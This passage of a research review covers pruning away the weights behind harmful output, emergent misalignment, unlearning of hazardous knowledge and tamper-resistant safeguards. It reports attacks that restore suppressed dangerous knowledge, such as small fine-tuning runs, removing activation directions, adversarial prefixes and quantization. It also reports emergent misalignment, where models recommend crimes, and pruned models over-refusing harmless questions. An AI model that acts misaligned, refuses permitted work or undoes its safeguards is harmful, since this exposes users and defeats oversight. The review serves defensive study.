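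The pruned models also became too cautious. Orgad and colleagues asked them harmless questions about personal finance, a subject close to requests that models learn to refuse, such as requests for help with insider trading. Llama's refusal rate rose from 2% to 70%. Qwen2.5-14B rarely refused but began 73% of its answers with an apology. General ability tests would not reveal this damage because they contain few such questions.

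When a pruned model did start a harmful answer, it sometimes repeated a single letter or got stuck in a loop, but its answers to trivia questions were as coherent as before. Pruning therefore seems to break the model's writing mainly on harmful subjects, where the model can produce nonsense instead of a safe answer.

### Random weights, other harms and facts

To test whether the choice of weights matters, Orgad and colleagues deleted 80,000 random weights, taking as many from each matrix as in the original set. This changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. They also kept the top-ranked weights and deleted the next group in the ranking. This reduced harmful answers, but by less than deleting the top-ranked weights did, and the gap was largest under the strongest attack. The score therefore picks out weights that matter for harmful answers.

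Different kinds of harmful responses depend on some of the same weights. The researchers chose weights using requests about one kind of harm, excluding requests that also involved a second kind. Deleting those weights also reduced harmful answers of the second kind. The sets of weights chosen for two kinds of harm overlapped more with each other than with a set chosen for trivia.

The same method doesn't isolate every ability it is applied to. When Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights that scored highest for answering trivia questions, harmfulness fell roughly in proportion to trivia accuracy. But factual knowledge is much broader than harmful answers, and many harmful answers need facts. A closer comparison would be a narrow, harmless subject, such as cooking. If recipes were as easy to remove as harmful answers, the separation would be weaker evidence that harm is special.

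### Few weights, spread widely

A small set of weights can be spread across many layers. Orgad and colleagues looked for the fewest consecutive layers in which pruning had the same effect as pruning the whole model. For refusal, five to seven layers were enough, such as layers 11 to 15 of Llama's 32. For harmful answers, the run had to cover half of Llama's layers (2 to 17), and in the two Qwen models even half was not enough.

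This result conflicts with *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (Ganguli and Moraffah, 2026), which traces harmful generation mainly to feed-forward blocks in late layers and to a sparse set of neurons in the last layer. In Llama, deleting only the selected weights in the second half of the network left the harmfulness score at 0.67, the same as without pruning. The two methods may identify different steps in producing a harmful answer. Late layers turn the model's internal state into words for both harmful and ordinary text, so a pruning method that spares the weights needed for ordinary text may leave out many late-layer weights that contribute to harmful answers.

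Refusal also shows why ending a behaviour by deleting some weights is only weak evidence that the behaviour is located in them. Orgad and colleagues ended refusals by deleting either of two sets of weights. They found the first set, which matters for writing refusals, with the method that Wei and colleagues used on Llama-2-Chat. The second set contained the weights with the most positive scores on harmful answers, which suppress those answers. The first method required deleting about 2,600 times as many weights as the second.

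The paper describes the overlap between the two sets as near zero, at 0.02% in Llama. But if this is the Jaccard index, which the paper uses for its other comparisons, the sets may overlap far more than the figure suggests. The index divides the number of weights in both sets by the number in at least one of them. When one set is 2,600 times larger than the other, the index can't exceed about 0.04%, so 0.02% would mean that the larger set contains about half of the smaller one.

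### Recognising harm without producing it

Recognising a harmful request requires some knowledge of the harm. Orgad and colleagues tested whether deleting the weights that support harmful answers also damages this knowledge. They asked the pruned models whether requests were harmful, and why.

After pruning, the models mostly refused to discuss the requests. Qwen2.5-14B declined 91% of the yes-or-no questions and 99% of the requests for an explanation, compared with almost none before pruning. The researchers therefore supplied the opening words of a reply, such as a neutral phrase leading up to "yes" or "no", and graded what came next.

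| Measure, with the opening words supplied | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after | Qwen2.5-14B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests recognised (%) | 99 → 100 | 99 → 90 |
| Harmless requests wrongly called harmful (%) | 2 → 32 | 0 → 8 |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |

The pruned models kept much more of their ability to recognise and explain harm than of their ability to produce harmful responses. But the pruned Llama misclassified almost a third of harmless requests as harmful, so the paper's claim that recognition and explanation "degrade minimally" is too strong.

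Deleting refusal weights did more damage to explanations. When Orgad and colleagues did this to Qwen2.5-14B using the method from Wei's team, the model's score for explanations fell to 2.4. When asked why a request to pirate software was harmful, the model answered that the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous and might refer to games about pirates. It could still write fluent harmful answers.

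Orgad and colleagues also describe a double dissociation between producing harmful answers and refusing, because deleting the weights for either one leaves the other intact. Neuropsychologists use such pairs of results as evidence that two abilities rely on separate mechanisms. The evidence is less clear here because refusing and complying are alternative responses to the same request, so weakening one tends to make the other more common even if both depend on a shared mechanism. The tests with refusal removed are more informative, since the pruned models still wrote fewer harmful answers when they could no longer refuse instead.

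Attempts to delete the ability to recognise harmful requests gave mixed results. In Llama, recognition, trivia accuracy and coherence declined together. In Qwen2.5-14B, pruning stopped the model from recognising harmful requests, and the paper reports that its other abilities stayed largely intact. But its average on the reasoning tests fell from 66% to 51%. The pruned model also answered "no" to virtually every question, harmful or not, so it may have lost the tendency to answer "yes" rather than the ability to recognise harm.

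Two studies of activations support a related distinction between recognising harm and refusing. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual mixture-of-experts model and found that information about harm was clearest in the middle layers, while the change that accompanies a refusal was largest in late layers. The harm and refusal directions were almost orthogonal, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.10. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) studied six Qwen models that can reason before answering. Harmfulness was still detectable in the activations during the reasoning, but the feed-forward blocks wrote strong refusal signals mainly when the answer began.

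### Bringing the ability back

Orgad and colleagues then fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful requests with harmful answers, which restored much of the models' ability to produce harmful content. Thirty examples can't teach a model the facts behind answers on many other subjects, so most of that knowledge must have survived the pruning. The deleted weights resemble the gain g in the toy network, because the model needed them to express knowledge stored in other weights.

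The recovery was incomplete. A second grader rated how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions, and the pruned models scored lower than unpruned models after the same fine-tuning. For example, when asked for a tool that writes fake business reviews, the unpruned Llama listed the tool's features in detail, while the pruned one gave only a name and a one-sentence description. The automated grader gave these answers 0.95 and 0.81, so its scores missed much of the difference.

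The remaining gap might close if an attacker used thousands of examples instead of 30 and chose ones with detailed answers. Measuring how usefulness rises with the number of examples would show whether pruning destroyed some knowledge or only made it slower to recover. This is also the main question in testing unlearning methods.

Orgad and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and a way to understand harmful responses, not as a defence ready for use. They also do not claim that the deleted weights are sufficient to produce harmful answers.

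### How separability changes during training

Pruning separated harmful answers from general ability most clearly in safety-trained models. In one comparison, the models were given the start of a harmful answer, and pruning could lower trivia accuracy by at most five points. Under these conditions, pruning cut harmfulness by 92% in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B but by only 48% in its base model.

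The Allen Institute for AI released copies of its open model OLMo 3 from successive stages of training, so the effect of pruning can be compared across stages. One later stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how much pruning could reduce harmfulness at each stage of the 7-billion-weight version, with the same five-point limit.

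| Training stage completed | Cut with opening supplied (%) | Cut with opening supplied and refusal removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 37.1 | not tested |
| Mid-training | 46.4 | not tested |
| Long texts | 70.4 | not tested |
| Example answers | 82.4 | 38.5 |
| DPO | 98.0 | 83.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1 | 72.8 |

Orgad and colleagues found that after training on example answers, pruning worked mostly by making the model refuse more, and it lost more than half of its effect when they removed refusal. After DPO, pruning worked well even without refusal. They conclude that safety training first adds a refusal gate and then compresses the ability to produce harmful answers into fewer weights.

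With refusal removed and before any pruning, the last three versions had similar harmfulness scores (0.60, 0.64 and 0.62). The difference therefore can't be explained by DPO having already made harmful answers less likely, and so easier to stop.

The evidence that safety training causes the compression is weaker. Separability had already risen sharply after training on long texts, before the model was trained to follow instructions. Pruning also cut harmfulness by more than 93% in the Qwen2.5 base models. Orgad and colleagues suggest that these models' training data included refusals, which would fit the high refusal rates they measured. Separability also increased with model size. Harmful answers were inseparable from general ability in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, but were easier to separate in larger ones.

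Other studies have found changes around the same stage. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) gave a larger OLMo model prompts containing demonstrations of it answering harmless requests. These demonstrations made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests after the stage of training on example answers, but not after DPO. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found a working refusal direction in OLMo after training on example answers, but removing it had a much larger effect in the versions from DPO onwards. The stages differ in their data as well as their methods, so none of these comparisons shows that DPO itself is responsible.

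A model's separability can increase without its behaviour becoming safer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often versions of OLMo 3 gave unsafe answers. On one test, the rate fell from 39.0% for the base model to 3.0% after training on example answers. It then rose with DPO, and the final chat model was at 3.9%. A developer looking only at these rates would have missed the internal change that Orgad and colleagues measured.

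These results suggest that safety training can change more than a model's refusals and still be easy to undo. In OLMo 3, later training also changed how the model produces harmful answers when it doesn't refuse, but the model kept the underlying knowledge, and an attacker could still get past its refusals. Chen, Perin and colleagues reproduced Llama-2-Chat's refusals of direct requests by changing only the output matrix, but that doesn't show that the original training changed nothing else.

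### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code may recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code.

Orgad and colleagues tested whether deleting weights before fine-tuning could limit this spread. They used three sets of bad advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports. For each set, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples, had it answer 1,000 further questions, and used the answers to score the weights. They then deleted the weights with the most negative scores from the original model and fine-tuned it on the same 5,000 examples.

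The pruned models gave substantially fewer misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while deleting random weights made no difference. Pruning limited the spread of the behaviour, but the models still learned to give bad advice on the training subject about as well as unpruned models did. Pruning sometimes weakened other abilities. For example, Qwen2.5-14B became significantly worse at coding after the pruning for extreme sports.

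This would be awkward as a defence, because the developer has to know which data will cause the problem and fine-tune a model on it first, and a developer who knows that could leave the data out. The method is mainly useful for studying how the behaviour spreads. The weights chosen for the three subjects overlapped more with each other than with those chosen for trivia, which suggests that different kinds of bad advice act partly through the same weights.

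The abstract of the April version, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, stated that the compression of harmful abilities explains emergent misalignment. The August abstract states only that a sparse set of weights contributes to it. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because when Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights behind harmful answers instead of those chosen for bad advice, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less. Complying with harmful requests and giving bad advice unprompted seem to depend on largely different weights.

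In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, one each on medicine, finance and sports. They ranked each copy's attention heads by how much they moved the model towards misaligned answers, and three heads were in the top five for all three copies. When they replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with that of the original model, misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Replacing random heads had much less effect. Between a quarter and three fifths of the misaligned answers remained, so other parts of the model must also contribute. The test used only nine questions.

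Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, intervened on activations instead. He identified a few directions in Qwen2.5-14B's residual stream that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained to give. The models that Orgad and colleagues pruned still learned to give such advice.

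When Nadaf blocked the same directions only after fine-tuning, while the model was writing its answers, misalignment fell by just 36%. The directions were necessary for the behaviour to form but much less so for the finished model to show it. Three attempts to edit the behaviour out of the weights after training also failed. In the most informative one, Nadaf removed the directions from the matrices that write to the residual stream, then added a signal along those directions to the activations. Misalignment reappeared at the same signal strength as in the unedited model. All three edits used the same method to translate the directions into weights, and Nadaf found that this method poorly matched the changes that fine-tuning makes, so a better-targeted edit might still work.

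## Unlearning hazardous knowledge

Orgad and colleagues needed only 30 examples to bring back much of what they had pruned from their models, because the facts behind harmful answers were still in the weights. Unlearning is meant to remove the facts themselves. If it worked, a model tricked or retrained into complying with a dangerous request would have little hazardous information to give.

### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

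Researchers need a way to measure dangerous knowledge without publishing it. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, borders on it or forms one component of it.

Experts removed anything they considered sensitive, including 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues kept private. Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable stand-in for the private ones. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge for misuse, but a high score doesn't show that it could put this knowledge together to complete the many steps of making a weapon.

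The same paper introduced RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which retrains a model so that dangerous text produces a useless internal representation. It uses a random direction u, which stays fixed, and one chosen layer. For text to be forgotten, such as the biology papers behind the questions, the loss is

L_forget = average of ‖h − c·u‖²

where h is a token's vector at that layer and c is a number that sets how large the new vector should be. For ordinary text from Wikipedia, the loss is

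L_retain = average of ‖h − h_0‖²

where h_0 is the vector that the original model produces. Training minimises L_forget + α L_retain, and α sets how strongly it protects ordinary text.

Suppose the vectors have two entries, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A token from a virology paper with the vector (1, −1) has a forget loss of 5² + 9² = 106, and training moves its vector towards the target. A token from an article about cricket, whose vector has drifted from (1, 2) to (1.5, 2), has a retain loss of 0.25. If α is 100, this drift adds 25 to the total loss, which discourages changes to the vectors for ordinary text.

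If the training succeeds, every token of dangerous text carries nearly the same large vector, whatever its topic. Normalisation should then shrink the rest of the token's content, much as it does on a first token with massive activations. This comparison is an inference, but it fits the paper's observation that larger activations in early layers are hard for later layers to process.

| Model | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
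|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

RMU brought all three models close to the 25% that guessing would score on dangerous topics, with little loss of general knowledge. However, some of the damage is not visible in the MMLU averages. Zephyr kept its knowledge of college biology but lost much of what it knew about introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues did not try to make the models unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

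The first robustness tests of RMU were encouraging. Probes trained on the unlearned models' activations did only slightly better than guessing, which the paper takes as a sign that RMU does more than hide information. An automated search for an adversarial suffix broke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but had not broken the unlearned version after 2,500.

A probe reads only activations, though, and RMU works by overwriting activations, so the result doesn't show what the weights still contain, especially as RMU changes only three layers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They designed RMU mainly for companies that keep their weights private, and they treat fine-tuning after unlearning as outside its scope.

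### Training on some facts and testing others

A relearning test fine-tunes an unlearned model and measures how quickly the lost ability returns. The result can be ambiguous because a model that answers a question correctly after training on the answer may have recovered the old knowledge or learned it again.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to separate the two. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that has truly unlearned the date should end up with weights that are not predictably different. In the language of information theory, the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y share no information:

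I(U(θ); Y) = 0

To estimate this, they divided each set of facts into five groups of 157 and unlearned all five in Llama 3 8B. They then retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. They chose facts that don't help a model guess one another. For example, learning when a battle took place doesn't teach it when a treaty was signed. Any improvement on the fifth group must therefore come mostly from information still in the weights.

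The experiments covered three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference, which trains a model to make the unwanted text less likely while keeping other text likely, and training on wrong answers. The facts to be unlearned were dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. When unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%, the retrained models always reached at least 88% of the score that the original model reached after the same retraining.

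The 88% recovery figure includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 60% on four-option questions, where guessing alone would score 25%. Recovering 88% of the original score means scoring about 53%, which is 80% of the original margin over guessing. Even after accounting for guesses, most of the knowledge had survived. Retraining also recovered most of the dates after stronger unlearning, with RMU set so high that accuracy on other material fell to 25%.

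To check that the test can detect hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model in which the facts were certain to remain. They taught it the birth years of invented people by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of these facts by training only the second half. Accuracy on the suppressed facts fell to 35%, and retraining on other birth years raised it to 83%.

In a separate experiment, researchers taught a model invented birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then tried to make it unlearn them. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so these two methods may have left very little of the information in the model. Facts added by fine-tuning seem easier to remove than facts from a model's original training. Benchmarks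 that use invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is, although this evidence comes from one dataset.

Recovering a fact shows that it was still in the network, but failing to recover it is weaker evidence that it was removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. The test also works only for separate facts, because a skill such as programming is hard to divide into parts where learning one doesn't help with the others.

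### Removing the suppression

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) mostly used interventions that could not teach a model anything dangerous. They compared the published RMU version of Zephyr with two versions they trained themselves. They trained one with NPO (negative preference optimisation), an unlearning method that treats dangerous answers as bad examples, and the other with DPO to teach ordinary refusal of the same topics. The original Zephyr scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions.

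| Intervention | RMU (%) | NPO (%) | Refusal training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 harmless examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Adding an optimised prefix to the prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting critical weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

Ten harmless examples can't have taught the models the answers. Removing directions restored all of the RMU model's accuracy without changing its weights, which is even clearer evidence that the knowledge survived. This would happen if RMU adds a large vector that drowns out the content of dangerous text, because removing that vector would let the later layers, which RMU never changed, use the content again.

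The deleted weights made up 0.9% of the RMU model, 2.0% of the NPO model and 2.4% of the model trained to refuse. Łucki and colleagues found them with the method that Wei and colleagues had used to find refusal weights in Llama-2-Chat. Łucki and colleagues describe it as a way to find neurons that only contribute to storing hazardous knowledge. However, accuracy rose by at least ten points after the deletion, when removing stored knowledge should have lowered it. The deleted weights therefore supported the suppression of knowledge that was stored elsewhere in the model.

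NPO was more robust than RMU, which suggests deeper unlearning, according to the paper. But NPO also did more general damage, lowering MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 52.1%, so some of the performance that wasn't recovered may have been general ability. Fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples fully restored the dangerous knowledge in all three models.

These scores don't measure how much practical help an attacker would get. RMU makes a model write gibberish on dangerous topics, and the prefixes that best restored its multiple-choice accuracy did not always let it hold a conversation again. Other prefixes made its answers fluent, but those answers were often wrong and overconfident. The facts survived unlearning, but a model can pick the right option without being able to explain it.

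### Rounding the weights

Unlearning can also be reversed without an attacker. Many people round a model's weights to 4 bits so it can run on a smaller computer. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this on models that had unlearned either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With unlearning methods that also try to preserve other abilities, the models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits changed little.

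Unlearning usually takes very small training steps to avoid general damage, so the weights hardly move and rounding can erase the change. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8. In the paper's rounding scheme, the levels are 0.1 apart with 4 bits and 0.00625 apart with 8 bits. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.23 to 0.22, both values round to 0.2 with 4 bits, and the change disappears. With 8 bits, they round to about 0.231 and 0.219, so the change remains.

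Rounding also reversed the side effects of unlearning, which supports this explanation. After one method removed the news articles, the model scored 23.1 on related knowledge it was supposed to keep. Rounding raised the score to 45.8, close to the original model's 48.2 after rounding. Rounding had made the unlearned model similar to the rounded original in general, including in what it was supposed to have forgotten.

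The percentages compare each model with the original at the same precision. When the original continued passages from the novels, its similarity to the true text was 99.8 at full precision and 85.3 after rounding. One unlearned model scored 13.0 and 75.6, or 13% and 89% of the original's scores. Part of the score on factual questions reflects what a model can work out from other sources. A model that never saw the news articles still scored 33.1 on questions about them, compared with 63.9 for the original.

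Zhang and colleagues then tried larger training steps, but only in the modules with the largest gradients on the text to be forgotten. This greatly reduced how much of the novels the rounded models could recite. But with one of the four methods, the rounded model became slightly better at answering questions about the books (36.9 compared with 34.2). With another, truthfulness and factual accuracy on general tests fell almost to zero. The result also depends heavily on the settings, so choosing modules by gradient is at best a partial remedy.

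### How newer methods are scored

*K-Bench*, a benchmark published in September 2026, evaluates thirteen methods and sorts current work into two families. Methods in the first family change the weights, on the assumption that a model's answers to held-out questions show what knowledge remains. The recovery experiments give strong reasons to doubt that assumption. Methods in the second family leave the weights unchanged and alter the prompt, the reasoning or the activations while the model runs. They preserve general ability well, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without these changes.

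The usual measurements have changed less than the methods. *Distinguishable Deletion* (May 2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) both measure hazardous unlearning by accuracy on WMDP and MMLU, and both test Zephyr-7B, a 2023 model. RMU already did well on this test in 2024, even though fine-tuning on ten examples could recover the dangerous knowledge. A better score can therefore show a better balance between suppression and general ability, but it can't show that a method removes more knowledge than RMU did.

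### Choosing parts by their function

One response is to choose more carefully which weights to change. Hase and colleagues had found that causal tracing hardly helps to choose where to edit a fact. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) confirm this in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, where changing the parts that such methods select often worked no better than changing the whole model, and sometimes worked worse. They argue that these methods fall short because they look only at a part's effect on the final answer.

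Their main example is which sport an athlete plays. In the models they studied, certain feed-forward blocks add information about the sport to the vector for the athlete's name. Later attention heads and blocks extract that information and turn it into an answer. Tracing tends to select these later parts because they affect the output most directly. The later parts resemble the gain g in the toy network, which every answer needs, while the earlier blocks are closer to w1. If only the extraction is disabled, the earlier blocks still supply the fact, and training or an unusual prompt could open up another way to retrieve it.

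Guo and colleagues located the earlier blocks by training probes on every layer and finding where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then trained Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the selected parts. To test whether the facts could be recovered, they retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten facts when causal tracing had chosen the parts, and about 20% when the researchers had targeted the earlier blocks.

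If these figures are accuracies, a model guessing among the three sports would get about a third right. A score of 20% is then no evidence that the original facts survived, and 63% overstates how many did. Probes gave similar results, and could still recover the true sport almost perfectly from early layers of the models edited by tracing.

This is good evidence that the choice of parts can matter, but the relearning result rests on one task. When the models had to forget every athlete in one sport, relearning was too easy to be informative, because a model that relearns half the basketball players can infer the answer for the other half. On the general facts in CounterFact, no version relearned anything, whichever parts the researchers had changed. Guo and colleagues also cite Hong and colleagues, who targeted the feed-forward blocks where traces of knowledge remained but found no practical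 way to erase those traces.

The method would be harder to apply to hazardous knowledge. An athlete's sport is a single label with three possible values, so it is easy to train a probe for it. Knowing how to make a pathogen more dangerous involves many facts and skills, some of which legitimate biologists also need. Even for sports, the selected parts were whole feed-forward blocks, far larger than a super weight or a few neurons.

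### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked what would happen if unlearning got a model's outputs exactly right. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's predictions on both languages, until the two gave almost identical outputs. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. They saw the same pattern when they trained a model that had learned arithmetic to match an oracle that had never seen multiplication or division.

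So even perfect behaviour on every tested prompt doesn't show that knowledge is gone. Lee and colleagues also trained a network with random starting weights to match the same oracle, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The two networks trained to match the oracle gave nearly the same outputs, but only one had previously been trained on Korean.

In practice there is no oracle, so they used an unlearned model as the teacher and trained a student to match its outputs, a process called distillation. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so knowledge the teacher has suppressed completely should not be passed on. With all three unlearning methods they tried, the students relearned more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

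How well distillation protects against the ability returning depends on how well the teacher suppresses it. On arithmetic, a teacher trained with RMU had 62% accuracy on the problems it was supposed to keep solving and 6.8% on the ones it was supposed to forget. A teacher trained for maximum uncertainty had 80% and 1.3%, and distilling it gave better protection.

Training a fresh network is expensive. A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model only partly and then repairs it by distillation:

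θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ is a weight in the unlearned model, N is random noise, and α and β set the amount of damage. If α is 0.6, β is 0.1, θ is 0.5 and N is 0.2, the new weight is 0.212. A larger α erases more of the old network, but the model then requires more training to recover its useful abilities. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as robust as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80% of the computation and needing labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

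That would still be expensive for a frontier model. But many developers already distil their models to make smaller ones, and for them unlearning the teacher first would be a modest extra step. The experiments on Korean used models with 100 million weights, and half of the training data was in the language to be forgotten. Lee and colleagues also report that UNDO makes unlearning more robust on WMDP, which is closer to the practical problem.

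### Confining the knowledge during training

The remaining approach is to choose where knowledge will be stored before the model learns it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) introduced this idea. During training, each example produces a gradient for every weight, and gradient routing multiplies these gradients by a mask that depends on the example. In most applications, the mask is 1 where an example may change the network and 0 elsewhere.

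Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed this into selective gradient masking, in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They tested it by removing biology from a model with 254 million weights, which they trained on English Wikipedia. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before training, they reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in every layer for biology.
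2. When the model trains on an article labelled as biology, it uses all its weights to make predictions, but only the reserved weights change.
3. When it trains on an article labelled as safe to keep, they set the reserved weights to zero, so that the model learns to work without them. Only 10% of the other articles get this treatment, and the rest, which count as unlabelled, train the whole model normally.
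4. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

An example with two weights shows how masking gradients differs from ordinary training. Suppose a model's output for a biology question is a + r, where r is the reserved weight. Both weights start at zero, and the right answer is 2. Ordinary training gives both weights the same gradient, so each ends at 1, and deleting r leaves half of the answer. If a mask blocks the gradient for a, training moves r to 2 and leaves a at zero, so deleting r removes the whole answer.

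The example also suggests why the method still works when there are mistakes in the labels. If someone fails to label a later copy of the same question, the model already answers 2, so the error is zero and training doesn't change a. In a real network this effect is only partial. Shilov and colleagues measured it in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This percentage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

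The paper's explanation for this is less certain than the measurement. Unlabelled Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did, but it changed the other weights almost as much as English text did. The paper suggests that the direction of those changes must matter as well as their size.

For the relearning test, they fine-tuned the Wikipedia model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. They did the same with a model treated with RMU and two models trained on filtered data.

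| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens needed (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after ordinary training | 50 | 13 |
| Trained without biology articles | 325 | 85 |
| Trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 350 | 92 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 |

Biology articles made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. To relearn biology, the RMU model needed less than a tenth of that amount, while the masked model needed about two thirds, which is close to learning the subject from scratch. The masked model had also kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the model trained with the stricter filter.

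Some of this resistance may come from the masked model being slightly worse in general. Masking lowered its general performance by as much as training with 5 to 6% less computation would have. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models of similar general quality, it eventually followed the same relearning curve as the model trained without biology articles. Both still relearned far more slowly than a model treated with RMU.

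Deleting a small set of weights had opposite effects in the RMU model and the model trained with masking. In the RMU model, deleting the critical weights, 0.9% of the total, restored dangerous knowledge because those weights were suppressing it. Deleting the weights that masking reserves removed biology knowledge, which the model then relearned slowly. Ablation alone doesn't test what the remaining weights could relearn. Masking gives a separate reason to expect them to hold little biology knowledge, since the labelled biology articles never changed them. But knowledge from unlabelled material can leak into them, so the relearning test is still necessary.

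To get this advantage, a developer has to decide before training what to confine, and has to label at least part of the data. One training run then produces two models. The complete version could serve vetted researchers, and the version without the reserved weights could serve everyone else. Someone could still supply the missing information in a prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this.

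The models were also too small for the WMDP benchmark to give meaningful results, so the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. Spanish and general biology stood in for dangerous knowledge, and biology probably made up a larger share of the training data than real hazardous material would. The method has not yet been shown to work in a model large enough to help someone build a weapon.

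*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) adapts selective gradient masking to mixture-of-experts models and tries to move hazardous knowledge that a model already has into a few designated experts. Training on hazardous text updates only those experts, training on general text updates only the original ones, and both update the routers. During training on general text, the router cannot choose the designated experts, so the original experts learn to process it without them. A developer could then remove the designated experts.

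The paper argues that the hazardous knowledge in the original experts loses its support and decays. Relying on this decay is less secure than never having put the knowledge there, because training on general text does not directly train those experts to erase it. The attention blocks and shared experts also stay frozen, along with anything hazardous they contain. To check what remains, one could adapt Deeb and Roger's test by removing the designated experts, retraining the model on some of the hazardous facts and seeing whether the others come back.

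## Tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight models

A company that hosts its own model can screen requests, monitor answers and close accounts. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains that these controls don't work for an open-weight model, because people run their own copies. The safeguard has to be in the weights, but anyone who has the weights can retrain them.

A tamper-resistant safeguard can only make misuse harder, not impossible, since someone with enough data and computing power could train a model from scratch. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) compare this with the way laboratories certify safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A claim that a model resists tampering also needs to specify the attacker's tools and budget. For language models, the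 budget is usually a number of fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples.

### Rehearsing the attack

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR (tampering attack resistance), which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. They assume an attacker who can change any weight but can train for only a limited number of steps, such as 500.

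TAR starts with ordinary unlearning, which pushes the model's internal vectors for hazardous text towards random ones. It then trains the model in two nested loops:

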